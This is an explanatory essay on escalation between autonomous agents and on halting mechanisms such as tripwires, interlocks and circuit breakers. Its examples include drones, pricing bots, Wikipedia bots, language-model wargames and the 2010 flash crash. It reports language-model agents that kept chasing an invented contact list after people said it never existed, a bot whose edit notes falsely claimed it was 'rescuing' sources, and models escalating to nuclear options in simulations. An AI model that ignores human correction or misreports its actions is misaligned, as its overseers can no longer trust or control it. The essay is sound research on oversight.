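# Tripwires, interlocks and neutral enforcement between autonomous agents

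## Agents with different owners in one space

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include trading programs, some uncrewed aircraft and boats, and software built on large language models. When every agent in a space belongs to one owner, that owner is responsible for preventing conflict among them. Preventing conflict is harder when agents owned by competitors or rival states share a market, a stretch of sea or a computer network. Two such agents can react to each other and escalate into a conflict that neither owner wanted. Engineers, regulators and navies have devised several kinds of rules to prevent this.

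Suppose two neighbouring states claim the same strait, and each keeps an armed patrol drone over it. The first drone is programmed to approach and identify any unknown aircraft within five kilometres, so it turns towards the second. The second is programmed to treat a fast approach as a possible attack, so it switches on its targeting radar and calls another drone from shore. The first is programmed to treat targeting radar as a hostile act, so it jams the radar and also calls for support. Within two minutes, four armed aircraft are over the strait or on their way there, without a human decision on either side.

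The encounter is hypothetical, but the hardware exists. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts 60 programmes in 17 countries to develop uncrewed vessels and reports that almost half of the vessels reviewed could carry weapons. Crewed and uncrewed craft from rival countries have already met. A Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, and a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023. Such meetings seem at least as likely as those between two drones, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of American and Chinese uncrewed craft from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

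The two drones escalated. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of hostile or competitive action, with each step prompted by the other side's last one. It need not involve weapons. *Caught in the Undertow* (Baker, 2025), a paper on uncrewed vessels and maritime law, describes rivals raising the stakes through social, political or economic pressure as well as military pressure. Two sellers' pricing programs also escalate when they keep undercutting each other. Whether escalation dies down or keeps growing depends on the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied after each side has reacted once. If the loop gain is above 1, the disturbance grows without limit.

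CNAS distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with a mishap. In inadvertent escalation, somebody acts deliberately but fails to foresee the reaction, as Germany did when it marched through Belgium in 1914 and brought Britain into the war. The drones over the strait are an example of inadvertent escalation, since every step they took was in somebody's plan. CNAS grants that few major wars have started in either way. It still expects the danger between the United States and China to grow, partly because an incident would probably happen in waters whose status they dispute and because striking first is such a large advantage in missile warfare.

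### Tripwires, interlocks and rules

Suppose the first drone had also been instructed to break off and fly home if a third aircraft appeared. That instruction is a tripwire, a preset condition that triggers a preset response, here a halt or a slowdown. A tripwire depends on what the agent's sensors pick up. If a flock of gulls shows up on radar as a third aircraft, the drone flies home unnecessarily, which is called a false trip. The designer also has to decide what "halt" means for a drone that cannot simply stop in mid-air. An agent's safe state is the condition it falls back to when it is stopped or loses contact. Choosing one is awkward over a disputed strait, because even a drone that only circles is still in airspace the neighbour claims.

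An interlock is a mechanism that makes an action impossible until a stated condition is true. A microwave oven's interlock prevents it from running with the door open. On the drone, an interlock could cut power to the jammer until an officer on shore turns a key, regardless of the drone program's assessment of the other side's radar.

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, against what and how far an agent may use force or another hostile measure. Both drones had such orders and followed them. The orders still leave the agent's program to judge whether a radar is aiming at it or only searching, and whether a fast approach is an attack. That discretion is useful in situations nobody foresaw, but it also led to the trouble over the strait.

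A tripwire reacts to something that has happened, an interlock prevents an act until a condition holds, and a rule of engagement guides the agent's own choice. The same limit can take any of these forms. For example, "no jamming without a person's consent" is a rule of engagement if it is written into the drone's orders, and its effectiveness then depends on how well the program interprets them. It is an interlock if it is built into the power supply. It is a tripwire if a monitor grounds the drone only after it has jammed the other side without consent.

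In military strategy, "tripwire" has nearly the opposite meaning. The small American garrison in West Berlin was a tripwire during the Cold War. It could not have held off a Soviet attack, but it was there to deter one, because an attack on it would have drawn the United States into a war. Crossing a deterrent tripwire of this sort triggers retaliation. The two senses are easy to confuse in a crisis. A state that announces a tripwire for its drones at the twelve-mile line may be promising that they will stop there, or threatening to fire on whoever crosses. Below, "tripwire" on its own means the kind that halts.

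One owner can install any of these alone. Rules of encounter need at least two owners, because they are shared rules for how different owners' agents behave when they meet, such as what distance they keep, what signals they give and who has right of way. Navies have long had such rules for crewed ships, but coverage of uncrewed craft is patchy. South China Morning Post's *China and US ‘need rules’ for underwater drone clashes*, written after the 2016 seizure, noted that the voluntary code 21 countries had agreed for unplanned meetings at sea did not extend to underwater drones.

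Rules of encounter depend on signals, which are acts or messages intended to tell the other side what an agent is about to do. For example, a drone might flash its lights before it turns. After an encounter, an owner may receive an unverified report, which is a claim about what happened, or who did it, that the recipient cannot check before acting. One example is a log from the owner's drone that records the other drone as having attacked first.

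Rivals worried about such misreadings can agree on practices that make them less likely, called confidence-building measures. CNAS sorts the traditional measures into exchanges of information, exchanges of observers or inspections, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on forces' activities and readiness.

The parties to a dispute can also accept a neutral third party, which is a person, body or program outside the dispute, as observer, mediator or enforcer. For two states flying drones over a strait, the observer might be an agency that tracks both states' drones with its own radar and tells both capitals who turned first. A mediator relays information or acts for those who delegate to it, but only an enforcer can compel the others. The most familiar enforcing device is the circuit breaker, a tripwire run by the operator of a shared system, which pauses everyone in it at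 once. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes them for marketplaces in which AI agents trade with each other.

### Why controls on one agent are not enough

Neither drone misbehaved in the encounter. An inspector who tested either one alone for compliance with its owner's orders would have passed it.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind observe that researchers designed most current safety methods, including training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning, for a single powerful system. An essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, makes a similar complaint about AI companies. They train models to refuse harmful requests, check an agent's intended actions before it takes them, and call in a human when it crosses a threshold, but only for their own agents. Finding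 out what happens when two companies' agents interact requires testing them together, and SIPRI found no framework that required or even enabled the companies to do so.

SIPRI gives the example of two cyber agents, one attacking a network for one state and the other defending it for another. The attacker might learn that more aggressive attacks get it further, and the defender might learn that hitting back protects its network better. Each would be doing its assigned task well, but together they would escalate towards cyberattacks with physical effects. This could happen without malfunction or malice, as long as both agents learn from what works. The scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has reported observing it.

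Sometimes one agent makes a mistake and others make it worse. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a public experiment in which several language-model agents that were supposed to be cooperating shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and had recently been corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. In an earlier announcement from the department, Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, said that a group of agents is not necessarily safe just because each agent in it is safe.

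A single well-built agent is enough to break the loop. If the first drone had kept flying when the radar came on, nothing more need have happened. This is a good reason for owners to build restraint into their own agents, but restraint puts an owner at a disadvantage when the other side does not share it. A drone that always gives way lets the neighbour control the strait. Tomašev and colleagues see the same problem in markets, where thorough safety checks add expense and delay, so the safer agent may lose business to the careless one. Each owner would also have to trust the other's restraint without proof.

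An owner also cannot stop the other side's agent. The first state can recall its own drone at any moment, but the second state's drones will still be there. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an American army officer and two co-authors argue that without a way to halt escalation on all sides, the usual remedy of keeping a human in charge may only delay it, and may even add to the confusion. Their evidence is an analogy with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms amplified a fall in American share prices and human investors made it worse by selling too. Markets differ from battlefields, so the analogy cannot show how likely a "flash war" is, but the argument that neither side can stop the other's agents does not depend on it.

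### Three tiers of governance

Much therefore depends on whether anyone has authority over all the agents in a space. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), the full Gradient Institute report that the Australian department commissioned, sorts deployments on this basis. It defines three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

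Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It can inspect, change or switch off any of them, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from. The agents can still fail together, as the hunt for the contact list shows, but the organisation can end the failure.

Federated governance begins when several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them as terms of entry. Each organisation governs its own agents, while the framework governs interactions between different organisations' agents through contracts and shared mechanisms such as identity checks, message formats and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators and two air traffic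 control systems, because both countries work within one international framework. The mediating party is neutral only while it has no agents of its own in the environment, and in Reid and colleagues' scheme a platform that enters its own agents counts as another participant.

No one governs an open environment as a whole. An agent may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with, or even whether it is dealing with an agent. An owner can respond by limiting its agent to a few harmless actions, or by adopting voluntary standards and dealing with others that have adopted them. The standards provide minimum common rules, but only among those who adopt them.

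Reid and colleagues wrote about language-model agents and do not claim that their framework applies to other kinds. Extending the tiers to drones and trading programs seems fairly safe, because the tiers depend on who governs the agents, not on how they were built.

How far a rule reaches depends on the tier. An interlock or a rule of engagement is built into the agent, so it works in all three tiers, but beyond the first it binds only one side. A rule of encounter binds whoever has agreed to it. A circuit breaker stops everyone, provided that someone runs the space. *Preventing a flash war* illustrates this with the New York Stock Exchange, where the exchange itself trips the breaker, and notes that combat has no equivalent body. Reid and colleagues find the same gap in open networks, where no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms.

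Some real cases have features of more than one tier. Rival navies share rules of encounter, some of them decades old, which resembles the federated tier. But CNAS points out that nothing prevents a state from breaking such an agreement, and in that respect the two drones over the strait are in the open tier.

The federated tier is most developed in markets, because trading and pricing programs meet on exchanges and platforms whose operators can see every order and suspend anyone. Armed craft of rival states meet in the air and at sea under shared rules, but no operator has authority over them. Language-model agents are the newest case and appear in all three tiers. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and the agents that dealt with outsiders mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits. Walmart already had agents negotiating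 with its suppliers, but the suppliers still used human negotiators.

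## How two agents drive each other upward

Each drone over the strait answered the other's last move with something slightly stronger. A simple model shows how the loop gain follows from the strength of each side's reactions. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, wrote equations of this kind for arms races in the 1930s. His equations used continuous time and had an extra term for the cost of arming, which slowed each side down. A turn-based version is easier to follow and suits programs better.

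Suppose two states count each other's patrol flights over the strait. The first flies some patrols every week regardless, and adds a multiple of whatever the second flew last. The second then does the same in reply. With x for the first state's flights, y for the second's, and n for the number of the round:

xₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ + g

yₙ₊₁ = b·xₙ₊₁ + h

The multipliers a and b are the strength of each side's reaction. The constants g and h are what each side would do even if the other stayed at home, and Richardson thought of them as standing grievances. Substituting the first line into the second gives:

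yₙ₊₁ = ab·yₙ + (bg + h)

So a full round multiplies the second state's flights by ab and adds a fixed amount. The product ab is the loop gain.

If a and b are 0.5 and g and h are 3, both states settle at six flights a week, because half of six plus three is six. Suppose a false alarm then makes the second state fly 14 in one week. The first replies with 10, the second comes down to 8, the first to 7, and the second to 6.5. The second state's excess over six shrinks from 8 to 2 to 0.5, a quarter of its size each round, because a times b is 0.25.

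If the multipliers are instead 1.5 and 0.8, the loop gain is 1.2. Ignoring the constants, the number of patrols grows by a fifth every round and doubles in about four. The second state always flies fewer patrols than it has just faced, so it could honestly call itself restrained, but its responses still help sustain the escalation. How much restraint one side needs to stop the growth depends on the other side's multiplier, which it may not know.

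A loop gain below 1 does not guarantee calm either. The second state settles at (bg + h) divided by (1 − ab), so at a loop gain of 0.95 the loop multiplies any steady push by 20. The number of agents also matters. If five agents each react to the sum of the other four's last moves with a multiplier of only 0.3, the total grows by a fifth at every step, since four times 0.3 is 1.2. Any two of them alone would calm down almost at once, so testing them in pairs would not reveal the problem.

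Real reactions are less regular than the linear model, because states run out of aircraft and some back down when pushed. A state that hopes to deter is betting that the other side's multiplier is negative, so that more pressure brings a weaker response. The model describes the early part of an exchange fairly well, before either side hits a limit or changes policy. Two booksellers' pricing programs once followed it almost exactly.

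### The $23 million book

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print text on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that the prices of both new copies had risen by the next day, so Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out how the sellers set them. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

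The first rule is ordinary undercutting. The second looks odd because a buyer can see the cheaper copy on the same page. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its long record of good reviews to attract buyers despite the higher price. If somebody ordered from it, it would have to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a markup.

The product of the two multipliers, the loop gain, is 1.268, so prices double in just under three rounds and grow a thousandfold in about 29. This fits the record, since bordeebook's price must have been about $2.2 million when Eisen first looked, and ten rounds at 1.268 take that to the peak of $23,698,655.93. Eisen watched for ten days, from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it to $134.97. Nobody recorded where the spiral began,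 but if it was near those prices, it had been running for about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day, before anyone stepped in.

Either seller could have prevented it with a different multiplier, though not with just any smaller one.

| bordeebook's multiplier | profnath's multiplier | Loop gain | Rounds to grow a thousandfold | At one round a day | At one round a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
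| 1.2706 | 0.9983 | 1.268 | 29 | a month | half a minute |
| 1.2706 | 0.85 | 1.080 | 90 | three months | a minute and a half |
| 1.05 | 0.9983 | 1.048 | 147 | five months | two and a half minutes |
| 1.2706 | 0.75 | 0.953 | never; prices halve in about 14 | – | – |

Either seller could have stopped the rise while the other's rule stayed the same. Profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%, or bordeebook would have had to keep its markup under 0.2%, which is useless to a reseller. Either change would have defeated most of the purpose of that seller's rule. The drones' owners had the same difficulty with restraint, though here the loss can be quantified.

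How long a disaster takes depends on the loop gain, which sets the number of rounds, and on the speed of the programs, which sets the length of each round. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* (2011) remarked that daily repricing kept the loop from spiralling totally out of control. At one round a day, 29 rounds take about a month, during which an employee might notice the price. At one round a second, they take about half a minute, and the whole climb from $135 to $23.7 million would take less than a minute. Trading programs, such as those in the flash crash of 2010, can react even faster.

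The loop gain a human supervisor can tolerate depends on how fast the rounds run. If a person needs ten minutes to see an alert, understand it and act, 600 rounds will pass in that time at one round a second. The loop gain must then stay below about 1.0012 for the disturbance to no more than double before the person acts. At one round a day, the same person could cope with almost any loop gain. A human's ability to intervene therefore depends on speed as much as on authority, and an owner who wants a human to always be able to intervene has to slow the rounds or hold the loop gain very close to 1.

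Eisen worked out both rules from a public web page, without access to either program. He and his colleagues soon wondered how someone might exploit sellers whose prices an outsider could predict to the fifth digit. He also doubted that this was the only case. Nobody seems to have meant any harm here, but a rival who knew an agent's multiplier could set off a loop on purpose.

### When undoing is not fighting

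Most hostile acts are harder to measure than prices, and a study of Wikipedia shows how badly a reasonable-looking measure can go wrong. Volunteers run bots on the encyclopedia to fix links, remove vandalism and do other chores. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) searched every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 for reverts, in which one account undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version. Over the decade, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while humans reverted other humans an average of three times each. On the Portuguese edition, the average for bots was 185. The study concluded that bots built to help could end up in fruitless fights lasting years.

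Bots make far more edits than people, which weakens the comparison with humans. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. They also thought the conflict had probably ended by 2013, when Wikipedia moved its links between languages into a central database, which left little for the bots that maintained those links to do.

The larger problem is that these reverts may not have been conflict at all. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, rebuilt the data for seven Wikipedia editions up to 2016 and found 561,936 cases in which one bot had reverted another in an article. The median revert came 62 days after the edit it undid. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot in return on that article. Pairs that reverted each other more than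 twice on one page accounted for about 1.5% of cases.

One supposed feud between bots concerned a page that redirected readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Human editors kept changing the dash in the article's title. Each change left the redirect pointing to the old title, and whichever bot reached it first repaired it. When the editors went back to an earlier title, the repair restored an earlier version of the redirect page, so it counted as a revert. Two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, appear in the record as opponents, although both were running the same code to do the same job.

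Routine repairs to forwarding pages and links between languages made up 95.8% of the bots' reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflict, and no more than 4% on their most cautious reading. Both had worked for the foundation behind Wikipedia, so they had some stake in a favorable finding. But they published their data and code, and anyone can see the delays and missing replies without inside knowledge.

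Some bot fights were real. In July 2016 a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT detected the broken references and restored them, and CyberBot II deleted them again. They went back and forth 41 times on one page in four days, and reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. In its edit notes, CyberBot II kept reporting that it was "rescuing" a source. Its developer switched it off soon after other editors complained. A slower dispute, over how to format links to mathematical topics, went on for two and a half years and 41 exchanges before anyone noticed.

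Even in these exchanges, each revert drew one revert in return. The loop gain was therefore 1, so the exchanges continued without growing and were not escalation in the sense used here.

An observer therefore learns very little about escalation by counting hostile-looking acts. The observer needs to know the multiplier, which is how much more one side does because the other did more. The forwarding-page bots moved in step because both were reacting to the human editors, and their multipliers towards each other were zero. Two navies that both send more patrols every fishing season would produce the same pattern in a table of incidents. To distinguish this pattern from escalation, an observer needs the time between act and reply, the size of each reply, and some independent knowledge of the agents' purpose. An agent's own account of its actions is not enough, as the "rescued" references show.

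### Do language models start out aggressive?

A person sets the multiplier in a pricing program, but a language model has no such setting. It learned from a vast body of human writing, and its owner steers it with instructions in ordinary words. If training gave models a strong tendency to escalate, two agents built on them could start a loop even though neither owner had written an aggressive rule.

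Most of this discussion started with an experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, eight copies of one model played eight invented nations for 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model summarised the consequences for all. To measure severity, the researchers scored de-escalation at −2, business as usual at 0, posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violent escalation at 28 and nuclear escalation at 60. They tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three opening situations.

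All five models built up their armed forces, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over a game. In games that began without a crisis, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose 156%, from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear strikes were rare, making up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in those games and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. But a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose them about 7% of the time.

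There are reasons to treat these results with caution. Average scores ended higher than they began in every group, but most of the rises were not statistically significant. The score also adds up mild and terrible acts on one scale, so many mild acts can outweigh a few terrible ones. In the games without an opening crisis, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama 2 averaged 4.44, which makes GPT-4 look about twice as escalatory. Yet GPT-4 took no violent action in those games, while Llama 2 took several per game and occasionally used nuclear weapons. The researchers also gave some nations the goal of overturning the existing world order, and warned that such details of the prompt probably affected the behaviour.

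In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested how much the prompt matters by rerunning a simplified version of the game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. The original prompt was about 1,800 words long. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think privately about de-escalation cut the average score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers without changing the prompt cut the score by 48%. The nations still escalated somewhat over the 14 days, and ten runs of one small model are weak evidence. Even so, the tendency to escalate is unlikely to be a fixed trait if one added instruction can more than halve it.

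The newest large test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses expert-written scenarios instead of a game. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI gave 151 scenarios to eight models. In 76 of them, the model had to say how far a nuclear-armed state should go in a crisis. It could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The other 75 dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed which state the model was advising, added or removed sentences that raised the pressure, shuffled the options and asked everything five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

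In the crisis scenarios, ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear option least often, 8% of the time, and GLM-4.7 most often, 23% of the time. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. Caution also did not carry over between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

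The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% of them the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 42%. Some of this instability may come from the test's settings, which left a good deal of randomness in the answers. Elbaum and Panter had found that reducing randomness made their model more predictable as well as milder. Instability matters more when two agents respond to each other than when people consult one for advice once, because a single unusually harsh reply becomes the input to the other side's next move.

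Jensen and colleagues give a good deal of support to the objection that the way a question is set up produces the model's answer. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of that gap may be a sound reading of each state's doctrine, which the design cannot separate from bias. Sentences that raised the pressure mattered less, adding at most 8 percentage points and making a significant difference for only three models. The list of options also mattered. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of crisis prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. There were no human answers to compare with, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of models.

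Even the language of the prompt can change a model's recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) held the history of a crisis fixed and varied only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

Researchers have proposed two explanations for the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data, which contains far more writing on coercion and deterrence than on how to back down. Rivera and colleagues had suggested much the same. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the game itself causes the escalation. They put two AI-run nuclear powers into a border crisis, expecting the near-universal nuclear use that Kenneth Payne had reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Instead, the players found ways out of the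 crisis, even after one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Because they ran each version only a few times, League and Dawson say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

The second explanation fits the evidence somewhat better, since small changes to goals and wording affect the results so much. It is not very comforting, because any agent deployed in a contested strait or a competitive market will have an objective, and the objectives of rival owners will usually conflict. So an agent that is peaceful until somebody tells it to win may well behave like Red in practice.

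None of these experiments measured a multiplier. The benchmark has no opponent, and in the wargames every player's behaviour changes at once, so the scores don't show whether an agent reacted strongly or would have armed itself anyway. A better test would present the same agent with a mild, a moderate and a severe move by the other side, many times each, with everything else fixed, and record how much more severe its replies become. Doing this for two companies' agents would give both multipliers, and their product would be a first estimate of how much the agents would escalate against each other.

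## Tripwires that halt activity

Owners who cannot keep the loop gain below 1 can still stop the loop with a tripwire. Either of the two booksellers could have set its program to stop repricing at $200, without changing either multiplier. If the spiral began near $135, this would have ended it within three rounds, because the other program would then have been reacting to a price that no longer moved.

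Designing a tripwire means deciding what to measure, where to set the threshold, what happens when something crosses it, whom the response halts, and how activity restarts. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange uses a tripwire called Stop Logic for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Stop Logic measures how far the price would jump if the exchange carried out the orders it has received. In 2010 the threshold was six index points in either direction, roughly half a per cent. If the jump would have exceeded that, the exchange stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The halt covered everyone in that market and nobody outside it. Trading restarted with the same auction that opens each day, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's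 transaction records.

Designers can easily forget to specify when activity may resume after a tripwire halts it. For example, a drone over a strait might be programmed to fly home when a third aircraft appears, but have no instruction about when to return to the strait. If its owner relaunches it immediately, the encounter resumes where it stopped.

### How most trips can be false

Suppose the drones over the strait have 10,000 encounters with other craft, 10 of them hostile. A sensor recognises 99% of hostile craft and mistakes 1% of harmless ones for hostile. On average, it trips in 9.9 of the hostile encounters and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About 91% of its roughly 110 trips are therefore false, although the sensor is right 99% of the time.

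With p for the proportion of encounters that are hostile, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the general rule is:

false share of trips = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + d·p]

When hostile encounters are rare, better detection hardly lowers the false share. Raising d from 99% to 100% leaves it at 91%. How often encounters are hostile matters far more. In a crisis where one encounter in ten was hostile, the same sensor's false share would be only 8%. If an owner tests a tripwire in wartime conditions and then leaves it running in peacetime, its false share will be much higher than it was in the tests.

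One remedy is to halt only when two sensors agree. If their errors are independent, both will mistake the same harmless craft for a hostile one only once in 10,000 times, and the share of halts that are false drops to about 9%. Missed hostile encounters rise from 0.1 to 0.2. That increase is small because the sensors are so good, but two sensors that each detect 80% of hostile craft would agree on only 64% of them.

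Independence here means that the second sensor is no more likely to err when the first has just erred. Real sensors often break this condition. A flock of gulls that fools one radar will probably fool another of the same make, and two language models trained on much the same text may misread the same message. The gain disappears quickly as errors overlap:

| Arrangement | True trips | False trips | False share |
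|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 99.9 | 91% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 9.8 | 1.0 | 9% |
| Second sensor repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9.8 | 10.0 | 50% |
| Second sensor repeats half of them | 9.8 | 50.0 | 84% |

An overlap of a tenth would make half the trips false, but testers could easily miss it because it shows up in only one harmless encounter in a thousand. The agents that searched for the invented contact list had an extreme version of this problem, since each treated another's output as independent evidence for the same mistake.

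### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented triggering of a market tripwire happened on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when worries about Greek debt had already made traders nervous. American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and mostly recovered within half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares.

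At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to passages quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Such a program speeds up when other programs trade more, even if they are only trading with each other. If each contract it sold changed hands more than about eleven times within the minute, 9% of the resulting volume would exceed the number it had just sold, so its own sales would make it sell faster.

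By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same minutes, investors selling to change their holdings sold more than 80,000 net, while those buying to change theirs took only about 50,000, according to staff report figures reproduced by Mother Jones (2010). The high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, could not hold the remaining 30,000. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts.

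So high-frequency traders passed the contracts around among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The fund's program measured only volume, so it treated this as a busy market with room for more sales. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

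At that moment Stop Logic tripped and halted trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and the E-mini soon began to climb. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The five-second pause probably helped, though a single event cannot prove it. The price turned exactly at the halt, and the regulators' staff concluded that the pause gave traders time to rethink and programs time to reset. But a price that has just fallen 5% for no lasting reason will attract buyers eventually, so it might have recovered without the pause.

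The damage continued elsewhere. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had reopened, according to Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*. The market-wide circuit breaker would have halted all trading, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The index fell 9.2% that day, according to the stock exchange IEX (2020), which adds that most people afterwards wished the breaker had tripped.

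Smaller halts may have made things worse. Many trading firms had tripwires and stopped trading when prices moved abnormally. The CFTC and SEC staff observed that one firm's withdrawal hardly matters, but a market can run out of buyers if many leave at once. The New York Stock Exchange also put some shares into a "go slow" mode while other exchanges continued to trade them at full speed. Unlike a pause that stops everyone together, pauses that stop traders one by one remove buyers from a market where selling continues.

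Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce this with software traders on two linked markets. When one market slowed down and the other followed, prices collapsed, and bringing the two slowdowns closer together led to prolonged instability. However, the researchers had programmed four of the traders to start selling as soon as the main market slowed, which weakens the result.

### Who caused it?

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported at the time that some traders found the official account unconvincing. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the fund's program could not have driven the price down by itself because it never placed orders that would execute immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work that found half of its orders were of that kind. Their own study found that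 high-frequency traders reacted to prices during the crash just as they had on the three days before it. This is evidence against a malfunction in their programs, but their normal behaviour could still have made the fall worse. The study isn't an independent check on the regulators, since the official account drew on an early version of it.

Lee and colleagues found no direct link to high-frequency trading. They blamed the number of programs reacting to the same signals in similar ways, and safety mechanisms that tripped at different times. In April 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included "spoofing" (placing orders one plans to cancel in order to mislead others) shortly before the crash.

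Stop Logic worked without an answer to any of this. It measured a sharp move in price and would have halted trading no matter who had started the fall. This is a considerable advantage for a neutral party, who can stop a dispute between two owners' agents before working out which of them is to blame. Halting only the guilty one would require more information.

Within about five weeks the regulators approved breakers for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped on every American exchange for the next five minutes. In September they extended the rule to about a thousand companies and some funds. The staff report also suggested blocking trades outside a band around the current price while letting trades inside it continue. Such a band is closer to an interlock than to a tripwire. American exchanges later adopted it, with a pause for shares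 that stay stuck at its edge. In January 2020 these pauses affected 1.4% of listed shares. In March, as the pandemic spread, they affected more than 28%, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

### The magnet effect

Traders change their behavior when they know a tripwire exists, a possibility left out of the calculation of false trips for the craft in the strait. If traders know the market will close after a 7% fall, and it has already fallen 6%, those who want to sell have a reason to hurry, and their selling makes the closure more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

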